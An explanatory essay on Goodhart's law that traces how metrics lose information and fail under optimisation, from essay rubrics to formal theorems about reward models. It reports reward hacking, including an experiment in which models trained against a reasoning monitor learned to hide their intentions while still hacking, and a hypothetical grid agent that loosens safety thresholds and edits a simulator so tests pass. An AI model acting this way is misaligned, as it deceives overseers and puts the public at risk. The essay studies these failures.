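# Why metrics fail when they are optimised: lost information and the pressure that exploits it

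## What a metric keeps, what it drops, and what it means to optimise it

A metric is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. Schools use exam marks in place of learning, governments use waiting times in place of good hospitals, and companies that build AI systems train them on a numerical reward in place of good answers. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Writers on management had described the pattern by the 1950s, and AI researchers have since reproduced it in experiments. They disagree about why it happens and whether it has to. One common explanation is that reducing something complex to a number loses information. Many different outcomes get the same number, so people who try to improve the number may produce bad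 outcomes.

Suppose a teacher wants pupils to argue a case well and marks their essays with a rubric, a fixed scoring sheet. The rubric gives up to four points for a clear thesis, one point for each source quoted (four at most), and up to two points for spelling. Ada states a clear thesis, supports it with two well-chosen sources and gets full marks for spelling, so she scores 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. Ben's thesis is vague and his four quotations have nothing to do with it, but his spelling is perfect, so he scores 2 + 4 + 2 = 8. If the teacher spent an hour on each essay without the rubric, Ada would get a 9 and Ben a 4.

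Quality of argument is the *target*, the thing the teacher cares about. The mark is the *metric*, or proxy, and it is a *scalar*, meaning a single number. *Compression* is the step from many different essays to a few possible marks, so someone who sees only an 8 cannot work back to the essay. The *metric error* is the mark minus the true value, so −1 for Ada and +4 for Ben. That subtraction makes sense only if both numbers are on the same scale. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) sets the same condition for the equivalent gap in AI training.

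An *optimiser* is any person, institution or algorithm that searches for outcomes with a higher score. It could be Ben, Ben's tutor, a school that enters its top-scoring essays for a prize, or a program that writes a thousand essays and keeps the one that scores highest. The optimiser doesn't have to know where the rubric is weak or intend to cheat. Wahi notes that keeping whatever scores high can be enough to fill the results with the metric's mistakes.

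### Omitting, misweighing and merging

Ben's score of 8 is flawed in three ways. The rubric omits a feature, since it has no line for whether the quotations support the thesis. It also weighs a feature wrongly, because sources can earn as many points as the thesis, though the teacher thinks the thesis matters far more. Finally, it merges different outcomes, because 4 + 2 + 2 and 2 + 4 + 2 both add up to 8.

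Each fault needs its own repair. Publishing the three row marks next to the total would undo the merging, so anyone could tell Ada's essay from Ben's. Penalising irrelevant quotations would still require a new line on the sheet. Changing the weights would put Ada ahead of Ben, but an essay with four irrelevant quotations would still tie with an otherwise identical essay whose quotations were relevant.

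Merging does no damage on its own, though it is what people usually mean when they complain that a number throws information away. If two essays are equally good, a teacher choosing between them loses nothing by having given them the same mark. A mark can also be badly wrong without merging anything. A rubric with enough decimal places could give every essay in the country a different mark, so that each essay could be identified from its mark alone, and its weights could still wrongly put Ben above Ada.

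Wahi makes the corresponding point about AI evaluation. Compression alone does not prove that a metric must fail, because a single number can preserve the whole ordering that a task needs. Some errors in a metric are also harmless. If a generous teacher adds two points to every essay's true value, every mark is wrong but the ranking is correct, so the top-scoring essay is still the best one. Errors do harm when they vary from essay to essay and tend to inflate the marks of the essays that the optimiser picks.

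AI researchers sort the errors a little differently. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a scheme by Pan and colleagues (2022) that lists misweighting, ontological and scope errors. Misweighting is giving the thesis and sources the wrong relative weights. An ontological error is measuring a different quantity instead of the concept, such as the number of sources instead of the use of evidence. A scope error is measuring the right thing in too few places, such as checking spelling only on the first page. The list omits merging, which fits the point above that merging outcomes is an error only when they differ in worth.

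### Observing and rewarding

So far nobody has reacted to the rubric. If the teacher keeps the marks private and uses them only to see whether the class is improving, Ben's 8 slightly misleads the teacher. But if the marks decide who gets a university place, pupils have a reason to paste in quotations, so the same rubric, with the same omissions, changes what they write. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) identifies both uses of metrics, measuring systems and motivating behaviour.

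In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell compared Chicago's voting statistics with its census data. The vote had elaborate safeguards against dishonesty, while the census had hardly any. Yet people in the region distrusted the vote counts and widely trusted the census (despite its undercount of young Black men), and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided jobs, money and power, so people had worked for years to corrupt them. Politicians had made no use of the census until shortly before he wrote, so nobody had much reason to distort it.

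A measure can influence behaviour even without a reward attached, though. Psych Safety's *Dysfunctional Consequences of Performance Measurements* summarises V. F. Ridgway's 1956 paper on performance measures in *Administrative Science Quarterly*. According to the summary, the paper's most quoted point is that staff tend to read even a purely informational measure as a statement of what matters in their job. Pupils who merely know that the teacher counts sources may start counting them too.

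### Optimisation pressure

*Optimisation pressure* is how intensely a process searches for a higher score. For pupils, this is a loose idea that combines stakes, time and coaching. It has an exact meaning for *best-of-n selection*, a very simple optimiser that draws n candidates independently from the same source, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. There is no pressure when n = 1, and the pressure increases with n.

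Suppose one essay in a hundred at this school is pure padding, with a blunt thesis, four irrelevant quotations and clean spelling, and gets full marks. Suppose no other essay gets full marks, because the good writers cite only two or three sources. Best-of-n then returns a padded essay whenever the pool contains one.

| Candidates drawn (n) | log n − (n − 1)/n, in nats | Chance that the winner is a padded essay |
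| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 10% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | over 99.9% |

The middle column shows how far selection has moved the essays from what the school ordinarily produces, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new distribution. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural.

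To derive the formula, we rank the possible essays from lowest-scoring to highest, assuming no ties, and replace each score with its rank u, a fraction between 0 and 1. A single random draw is equally likely to have any rank, so its density is 1 throughout. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n draws can be the best and the other n − 1 must then rank below it. The divergence is therefore log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u for the best of n draws. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000 this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats. Past the first few draws, each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats.

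*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this expression, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. It is close to the true value only when the same candidate is unlikely to be drawn twice. The paper's counterexample is a source with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. For any n, selection can at most return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.7 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same kind of bound for other measures of divergence.

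Tied scores also impose a ceiling on the divergence. In the school above, one essay in a hundred gets full marks. Once the winner always comes from that group, further draws change nothing, because the rubric can't rank one full-mark essay above another. The divergence stops at log 100, or 4.6 nats, even though the formula gives 5.9 for n = 1,000 and keeps rising with n. Compressing essays into coarse scores therefore limits how far selection can go. Here selection stops at the worst possible point, but the same ceiling would be harmless if the full-mark essays were the good ones.

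Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the formula to measure pressure when selecting among language model answers, with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. When they applied too much pressure, the score kept rising while the thing it stood for got worse, which they call *overoptimisation*. KL divergence is a good measure of pressure within one method, but they warn against using it to compare different kinds of optimiser. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model step by step towards higher reward, produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal while adding almost no divergence.

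### Four statements that people treat as one law

Ridgway's 1956 paper is the earliest and mildest of the usual references. Ridgway calls quantitative measures useful tools but objects to their indiscriminate use, adding that "the cure is sometimes worse than the disease" (quoted in Ness Labs' *The fallacy of “what gets measured gets managed”*). This leaves room for measures whose benefits outweigh their harms, but Ridgway did not think that more numbers would solve the problem. According to a summary by Martin, an accounting professor, Ridgway found bad consequences from single measures, sets of several measures and composites that combine them.

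Campbell published versions of his law from 1969 onwards. The familiar wording comes from the 1976 text, which grew out of a talk he gave in Hungary in 1974, and it contains two laws. The more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the likelier it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The first can happen without the second, and Campbell illustrates both with police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. Officers corrupt the statistic when they leave a complaint unrecorded until they have solved it. They also distort justice itself when they reward a burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to extra burglaries, some of which he may not have committed. Campbell says achievement tests may well be valuable indicators under normal teaching, but once scores become the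 goal of teaching, they lose that value and distort the teaching as well. People who quote Campbell rarely mention that he limited both laws to "at least" the American scene and called his own evidence mostly anecdotal.

Goodhart's law was originally about monetary policy. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), a reprint of his 1975 paper, starts with the new approach to monetary control that the British authorities adopted in 1971 and the trouble they had running it. Central banks in several countries were then choosing a measure of the money supply to steer by, usually the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend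 to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Goodhart's claim is about a correlation, which can break down without anyone cheating. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of a government that notices that wedding ring sales predict births and restricts ring sales to slow population growth. Couples then marry without rings or have children without marrying, and the correlation disappears. In banking, there was also some evasion. McIntyre (2000) quotes an encyclopaedia's explanation that financial institutions can easily devise new types of asset that fall outside the authorities' controls.

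The sentence most people now quote as Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the number people aim at, called the metric above.) The sentence appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities that builds on work by Keith Hoskin. Her example is the upper second-class degree, which reveals less about an individual student the more everyone expects one. Her wording has no qualifier such as "tend to" or "the more", so it is the most sweeping of the four. But it is a weaker claim than Campbell's in one respect, because it doesn't imply that the activity being measured gets worse; a degree class can stop distinguishing between students while they learn exactly as much as before.

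The phrase has kept spreading. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, a glossary entry on research practice, defines it as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, which is closer to Ridgway's remark about informational measures than to anything Goodhart said in Sydney. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) suggests that the term's meaning may no longer be clear, and splits it into several kinds of failure. A correlation breaking down, a measure becoming uninformative and a process getting worse are different events, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

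### The compression argument

The argument from lost information is about the worst of those events, the one in which the target itself suffers. In steps it runs like this:

1. The target depends on many features of an outcome, and the metric reduces them to one number.
2. As a result, some outcomes of very different worth get the same score, or the worse outcome gets the higher one.
3. An optimiser chooses by score.
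4. The harder the optimiser searches, the more it turns up outcomes that were rare or unknown when somebody judged the metric a good guide.
5. Some of the outcomes within its reach are bad and score higher than any good one, or score just as high and cost less to produce.
6. So under enough pressure the optimiser settles on bad outcomes, and the score gives no warning.

Premise 5 carries most of the weight. If Ada's and Ben's essays both get an 8, a pupil who cares only about marks has no reason yet to write Ben's. The reason appears when four pasted quotations take ten minutes and a good argument takes a weekend, or when a little more padding lifts the mark to a 10. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which advances a version of this argument for AI under the name Proxy Compression Hypothesis, relies on cost in the same way: training pushes a model into the metric's blind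 spots because high reward is cheaper to get there. (It adds a further force, that models and their evaluators adapt to each other during training, which the steps above leave out by holding the metric fixed.)

There are four main views of the argument. The first is that premise 5 holds for any fixed metric that leaves out something of value, so failure is certain once the pressure is high enough. The second is that premise 5 has to be checked for each metric, by finding out how large its errors are and whether they are concentrated among the top scores. The third, from the economics of incentives, accepts that bad high-scoring outcomes exist but focuses on the words "enough pressure". An employer decides how much pay depends on the metric, and can set that low enough for an imperfect metric to do more good than harm. The fourth is that the argument overlooks an earlier harm. A class that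 uses the rubric for a year may come to care about marks instead of arguments, which is a loss even if no pupil ever pastes in a quotation.

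## The case that every fixed metric fails under enough optimisation

Nobody can write down everything they care about, so every metric leaves something out or gets some trade-off wrong. People who think failure is certain argue that a strong enough search will always find these flaws. For example, a program that tries a million essays against a teacher's rubric will try kinds that no teacher has imagined, whereas a pupil with one free evening will write roughly what the teacher had in mind. Several researchers have turned this argument into a theorem, but their proofs depend heavily on their assumptions.

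### Compression, search and adaptation

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain *reward hacking*, which is behaviour that raises an AI system's reward without serving the reward's purpose. The hypothesis attributes reward hacking to a combination of compression, search, and the mutual adaptation of the system and its evaluator.

The information lost in compression depends on the training method. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. This reduces the judgements of many people in many contexts to a single number, and the reward model learns to favour whatever tended to win approval, such as an authoritative tone or tidy formatting. In another, an AI judge replaces the people, so the score omits whatever that judge tends to overlook. Automatic checkers, such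 as unit tests for code or answer keys for mathematics, also lose information, although they look more robust. They typically inspect only the end result, so a lucky guess with invented working gets the same score as a real derivation.

Search then amplifies the features that survive compression. Length and deference are easier to produce than better reasoning, so training shifts towards them. Mutual adaptation begins when developers notice a hack and repair the evaluator, because the system then trains against the repaired version. The survey cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected reward hacking by reading coding models' written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training signal, models learned to keep their intentions out of that reasoning and carried on hacking.

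The survey calls reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks", but doesn't prove it. As with the compression argument in general, the conclusion follows only if bad answers that score well take little effort to produce and optimisation can reach them. That is often true of language models, but it is an assumption of the hypothesis. Mutual adaptation is a reason to doubt that repairs to the metric will keep up, so it matters only once someone starts making them.

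### The analogy with overfitting

Strathern's sentence describes how the measure goes bad, but not what happens to the thing it measures. The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has proposed a "strong version" of Goodhart's law, in which effectively optimising the measure makes the thing being measured worse, and can leave it much worse than if people had done nothing.

The argument is an analogy with *overfitting*. A model trained on a sample first learns patterns that hold in general, and later learns quirks of the sample. Its score on the sample keeps improving while its performance on new cases stops improving and then often gets worse. In this report's terms, the score on the sample is the metric and performance on new cases is the target. Once the model has made the improvements that raise both, it can raise the metric further only in ways that don't help the target. Sohl-Dickstein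 thinks the same happens when schools get too efficient at raising test scores, and in many other institutions.

The analogy is a good reason to expect this pattern often, though not always. Sohl-Dickstein's own illustration fits models of three sizes to the same ten data points. A model with four adjustable parameters cannot pass through all ten, so it gives a smooth approximation. A model with ten parameters passes through every point but takes extreme values elsewhere. A model with 10,000 parameters also passes through every point but stays smooth in between. Both larger models score perfectly on the metric, but only the one with ten parameters does badly on the target.

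Overfitting also has a different cause from the faults in the teacher's rubric. It comes from having too few examples, so more examples reduce it. If the rubric has no line for relevance, marking more essays won't make it measure relevance.

### A fixed budget and an omitted attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model in which a metric fails solely because it leaves out some of what people value. The world has L attributes that people value, and its total value rises when any one of them rises and the others stay the same. The metric depends on only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those J. Raising any attribute uses more resources, and total resource use has a limit. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The optimiser changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, until the metric reaches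 its maximum. The model assumes nothing else about the steps.

Their example is an online platform that ranks posts. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put ad revenue and engagement quality into the metric and leave out diversity and well-being.

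By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If well-being were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on ad revenue. That would raise the metric, so the state couldn't have been final. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made the point informally. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes his remark that a system like this "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

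Driving an attribute to its floor isn't always bad, though. Neth gives a case with two attributes, x and y, whose sum can be at most 5. The total value is x + 2y and the metric is y. With floors at zero, optimising the metric leads to x = 0 and y = 5. This state also has the highest possible value, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and both count equally towards the limit of 5.

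Theorem 2 gives a condition for real harm. Choose any level of value, however dismal. Complete optimisation of the metric will end below that level if two things are true:

- For every level of value, the states that are both affordable and at least that good form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that a large enough move in any direction either breaks the budget or takes value below the level.
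- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The proof extends the reasoning behind Theorem 1. The feasible states that reach the chosen level of value form a compact set, so one of them has the highest metric score in the set. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state frees resources to raise one that the metric counts. The new state is feasible and scores higher than anything in the set, so it lies outside the set and its value is below the chosen level. The optimiser moves towards the highest feasible score, so it must eventually leave the set for good. The floor matters because the proof requires that the omitted attribute can be lowered.

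Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a converse. If compactness fails, some incomplete metric has a route to its maximum along which value keeps returning to a fixed level. Compactness is therefore the exact condition separating worlds where optimising any incomplete metric can cause arbitrarily large losses of value from worlds where some incomplete metrics are safer.

Suppose four attributes all start at 0 and value is their sum. The sum of exp(attribute) over the four can't exceed 4, and the starting state uses all of this budget because exp(0) = 1. The compactness condition holds because no attribute can exceed log 4, about 1.39, so none can fall below u − 4.16 if value is to stay above some level u. The metric counts only two of the attributes, so the optimiser pushes the other two to their floor and splits the freed budget equally between the two that are counted.

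| Floor of the two omitted attributes | Final metric score | Final total value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.98 | −1.02 |
| −2 | 1.25 | −2.75 |
| −5 | 1.38 | −8.62 |
| −10 | 1.39 | −18.61 |

With a floor of −10, the optimiser raises the metric by about 1.39 and lowers the omitted attributes by a total of 20. Most of that damage adds almost nothing to the metric. Lowering both omitted attributes from −5 to −10 adds less than 0.01 to the metric and reduces value by 10, but an optimiser that maximises only the metric does it anyway. The starting state here is the best one available, so any change is a loss. Other starting states lead to the same final state, which is just as bad even if the optimiser does some good on the way.

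### How far the omitted attributes can fall

That example depends entirely on the floors. The budget for Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's platform has a different shape, in which the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the floors are at zero and the platform starts with 1 for ad revenue, 1 for engagement quality, 5 for diversity and 5 for well-being, giving a total value of 12.

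This start uses only 52 of the 100 units, so the optimiser can raise revenue and engagement to 5 each without reducing diversity or well-being. The total is then 20, the most this budget allows. The metric can still go higher, so the optimiser cuts diversity and well-being to zero and raises revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each, which lowers the total to 14.1. This is overoptimisation, but the platform is still better off than it was before optimisation.

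Whether optimising the metric helps or harms depends on where the platform starts. If diversity and well-being begin at 7 each, the platform is worth 16, and the same metric again takes it to 14.1, which is now a loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that diversity and well-being start high. They find that value eventually drops below its starting level whichever two attributes the metric counts, and they attribute this to Theorem 2. But the unlimited harm in the theorem can't occur with this budget, because the square of a negative number is positive. Pushing well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, so the optimiser stops at zero.

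Neth also objects that the theorem needs low floors, and that its compactness condition rules out any target with a worst case. The condition requires the feasible states that are at least as good as any given level to form a compact set. If things can't get worse than some level, every feasible state is at least that good. The model's resource constraint puts no lower limit on the attributes (the floors are a separate condition), so these states extend without end and can't form a compact set. Yet people can be harmed even if there is a limit to how bad life can get. Neth's example passes the total value through an S-shaped function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. This leaves the ranking of states unchanged, so the optimiser does the same kind of damage, but Theorem 2 no longer applies.

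Neth's replacement condition, *Actual Balance*, holds when some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. Together with Theorem 1, the condition implies that optimising the metric eventually makes things worse than they are now. A platform at (3, 3, 6, 6), worth 18, meets the condition because no feasible state with zero well-being is worth more than 17.3. Optimising the metric that counts revenue and engagement takes this platform to a state worth 14.1. The platform that started at 16 also ends up worse off but doesn't meet the condition, so the condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary.

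Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, but it gives people who use a metric a test they can apply. For each thing the metric omits, they can ask whether losing it completely would outweigh any possible gain elsewhere. An essay rubric can probably omit handwriting safely, since a brilliant essay in terrible handwriting is still worth having, but it probably can't safely omit whether the evidence is relevant.

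Both theorems also concern the end of the process. Neth points out that nobody can use them to predict how soon value will start to fall without adding assumptions about the optimiser's route. A metric could fail under complete optimisation and still serve a school well for decades. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can gain if they update the metric in time or keep the optimiser from affecting what the metric omits.

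Omissions may become harder to avoid as AI systems get more capable. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which builds on economists' multitask model of incentives, calls reward hacking a "structural inevitability" when evaluation covers fewer dimensions than the true objective. It assumes that the dimensions of quality grow combinatorially as an AI agent gets more tools, while developers can add only a limited number of checks per tool. For example, going from 10 tools to 100 increases the number of possible pairs from 45 to 4,950, a factor of 110, but if developers write one check per tool, the number of checks grows only tenfold. Under this assumption, the share of quality that the evaluation covers shrinks towards zero. But the paper also assumes that the new combinations matter, and in practice many of them might not.

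### Metrics that leave nothing out

Even if a designer lists every attribute, the metric can still weigh them wrongly. If the platform's metric counts all four attributes but gives ad revenue ten times the weight of each of the others, the optimiser ends at about 9.9 for revenue and 1.0 for each of the rest. The total is 12.8, which is worse than the 14.1 from the metric that ignores diversity and well-being.

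Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, worked out how bad such metrics can be. If a metric rises with every attribute, optimising it leads to the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. This prevents the optimiser from wasting resources. But when the possible states are bounded, any point on the frontier is the maximum of some metric of this kind, so the worst case is the least valuable point on the frontier. For the platform, that is a state with the whole budget in one attribute and a total of 10. In the paper's example, an AI agent runs a restaurant, and its metric rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the metric can peak where the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely.

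Skalse and colleagues (2022) give a more general result about imperfect rewards, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates. Two reward functions are *unhackable* if no change of behaviour raises one and lowers the other. When an AI system can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all behaviours identically or one rates them all the same.

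Suppose the true value is 2a + b and the metric is a + b. Lowering a by 2 and raising b by 3 raises the metric by 1 but lowers the true value by 1. A similar move exists whenever the metric's weights are not simply a rescaling of the true value's weights. The theorem proves that a harmful move exists, but not that an optimiser will make one.

The result changes when the system has only a finite list of behaviours to choose from. Apart from some degenerate cases, every reward function then has an imperfect substitute that is non-trivial and unhackable. For example, the substitute can give the same score to two behaviours that differ in worth, but never rank a worse behaviour above a better one. It loses information, but raising its score can't lower the true value. So part of the case for certain failure depends on how freely the optimiser can vary its behaviour.

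Testing a metric before use doesn't remove the danger either. Cross and colleagues imagine researchers who accept a metric if it agrees closely enough with human values across the possible states of the world. In one example, an AI agent controls two switches at a railway junction, giving four possible settings. People rate these 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. A metric that copies the first three ratings but gives the crash a 1.0 is wrong about only one setting in four, yet optimising it causes the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and one such wrong rating is still enough to cause a crash. If people rate no state as perfect, only a test that demands agreement on all states excludes every such metric.

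When the states of the world vary continuously, a metric can pass a very strict accuracy test and still fail when optimised. Cross and colleagues consider a test that lets the metric differ from the true value by more than a small tolerance in only a tiny fraction of cases. They prove that there is always a metric that passes this test but leads to the worst possible state when optimised. They construct it by adding a very thin spike to the true value function at its lowest point. A random check will almost certainly miss the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser will find its peak.

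Such a metric is quite artificial, as they admit. They expect the most natural metrics that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values, and their theorem gives no probability that training would produce a bad one. So they have shown that this kind of test can't guarantee safety, but not that a typical metric that passes will fail.

### How much information a safe metric needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a minimum number of bits of information about people's values that a metric must contain before a very capable AI system can safely maximise it. This minimum applies to what they call consequentialist metrics, which score outcomes and ignore the actions that led to them.

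Marklund and colleagues use the running example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce the count and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass, which creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. The company could forbid both tricks once someone thought of them, but there are far too many possible tricks to list in advance. An incompetent agent would be fairly safe, because it could hardly get a code change accepted. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a suitably limited agent can do some good even with a poor metric.

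They call a result catastrophic if its average value falls below a threshold t, set between two baselines. The higher baseline, the *contemporary value*, is the best average result available to an agent that knows nothing about the world or the goal, and is roughly how things stand before anyone uses AI. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network, for example, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The lower baseline, the *primordial value*, is the best average result from skilled pursuit of an unrelated goal, and they take it to be close to zero. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random goal is much more dangerous than the untrained one, because it would rearrange the world to suit a goal that has nothing to do with people.

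Theorem 1 is that, to stay at or above the threshold, the metric must contain at least this many bits of information about people's true values:

(1/p) × [t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

Here q is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the results behind it, and p measures *attainability*. For each outcome, Marklund and colleagues calculate the probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over all the ways the world might work. The largest of these averages is p.

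The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability t and another with probability q. It grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, but it grows slowly as q shrinks. With t = 0.5, it is about 4 bits when q = 0.001 and only about 19 bits when q is a billion times smaller. So unless safe outcomes are extremely rare, a large bound has to come from the factor 1/p.

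That factor appears because a safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it. Suppose each outcome has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attainable, as if the outcomes were sorted at random into a thousand boxes and only one box will be open. The agent takes the highest-scoring outcome in the open box. The designer has to write the metric without knowing which box that will be, so the top-scoring outcome has to be safe in a large enough share of the boxes. If this takes 4 bits per box on average, it takes about 4,000 bits in all. If the chance is one in a billion instead, it takes about 4 billion bits. Each paired comparison used to train a reward model provides at most one bit, so the designer would need billions of comparisons.

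The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that a blackout would be terrible in one city would not help predict how bad one would be in another. People's values are far from independent, and learned reward models work only because judgements about some outcomes carry over to others.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly address it in their Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into cells so that all outcomes in a cell have the same value and the values of different cells are independent. The bound stays the same, except that p is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the most attainable cell. Carrying judgements over from one outcome to another therefore helps only if a whole cell is easier to reach than a single outcome. They argue that it might not be, because in a deterministic world, if the outcomes in a cell are either all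 attainable or all unattainable, reaching the cell is exactly as hard as reaching one of them.

This answer assumes that the outcomes in a cell are attainable together. Suppose instead that a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one of them about 63% of the time, and with the numbers used above, the bound falls from 4 million bits to about 6 bits. A broad category such as "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" covers far more than a million detailed outcomes, so the bound depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth.

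Theorem 1 also assumes that people's values are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable, and that the designer learns nothing more about the world while writing the metric. A grid company knows a lot about what its grid can do, and such knowledge tends to make p larger and the bound smaller.

For the grid agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome, meaning a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes. A sufficient contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would make a safe metric impractical. But the terabytes are needed to describe one particular future in full, whereas the expression in square brackets measures only the information needed to pick out some safe future, which is much less if there are many of them. Marklund and colleagues' estimate is right only if safe futures are so rare that finding any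 of them takes about as much information as describing one completely.

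## The case that failure depends on where the metric's errors lie

On the conditional view, how often a search finds a bad outcome that scores highly depends on how common the metric's large errors are and whether they fall on good or bad outcomes. Proving that such an outcome exists doesn't establish how often a search will find one. Even a metric that leaves out a great deal can still work under heavy optimisation if its errors are unrelated to quality.

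### Garrabrant's four kinds of failure

The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant sorted the failures that people call Goodhart's law into four kinds, and Manheim and Garrabrant later gave each a simple mathematical model. Two of the four kinds require only selection by score. *Regressional* failure happens because selecting high scores also selects errors that raise the score. If a marker's mood randomly adds or subtracts a point, the essay with the top mark is probably good, but the marker was probably also in a good mood, so the essay is slightly worse than its mark. *Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so the usual link between readings and storm damage stops holding near the top of the scale.

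The other two kinds of failure need somebody to act. In *causal* failure, a person changes the metric by a route that bypasses the target, like a teacher who alters pupils' grades without teaching them anything. In *adversarial* failure, other people with their own goals respond to the metric. The standard example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras for the reward and the number of cobras increased.

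*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be much use, and that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is good, because choosing the highest score is never a mistake when regressional failure is the only problem. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* treats regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid, whereas adversarial failure involves someone working against them.

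### Normal errors and heavy-tailed errors

Suppose an essay's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both follow a normal curve with mean 0 and variance 1. If an essay scores 6, the best estimate of its true value is 3, because the value and the error vary equally and so each contributes half the score on average. If their variances differ, the expected true value is the score multiplied by the true value's share of the total variance.

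An essay that scores 6 is, on average, worth less than its score, but it is still a better choice than one that scores 5, whose expected value is 2.5. Choosing from more essays therefore keeps improving the expected result. The best-scoring of 10 essays has an average score of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. For the best-scoring of 1,000, the averages are 4.6 and 2.3, and for the best-scoring of a million, they are 6.9 and 3.4.

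Whether the metric fails depends on the shape of its error distribution. Suppose that half the essays are good and worth 1, the other half are bad and worth 0, and each essay's score is its worth plus an error. If a school keeps every essay that scores at least t, a good essay needs an error of at least t − 1 to be kept, and a bad one needs an error of at least t. The share of good essays among those kept depends only on how much rarer errors of at least t are than errors of at least t − 1.

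The table compares a normal error with standard deviation 1, an exponential error with mean 1, and a heavy-tailed error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ (for x of at least 1).

| Cut-off score t | Good essays kept, normal error | Good essays kept, exponential error | Good essays kept, heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
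| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

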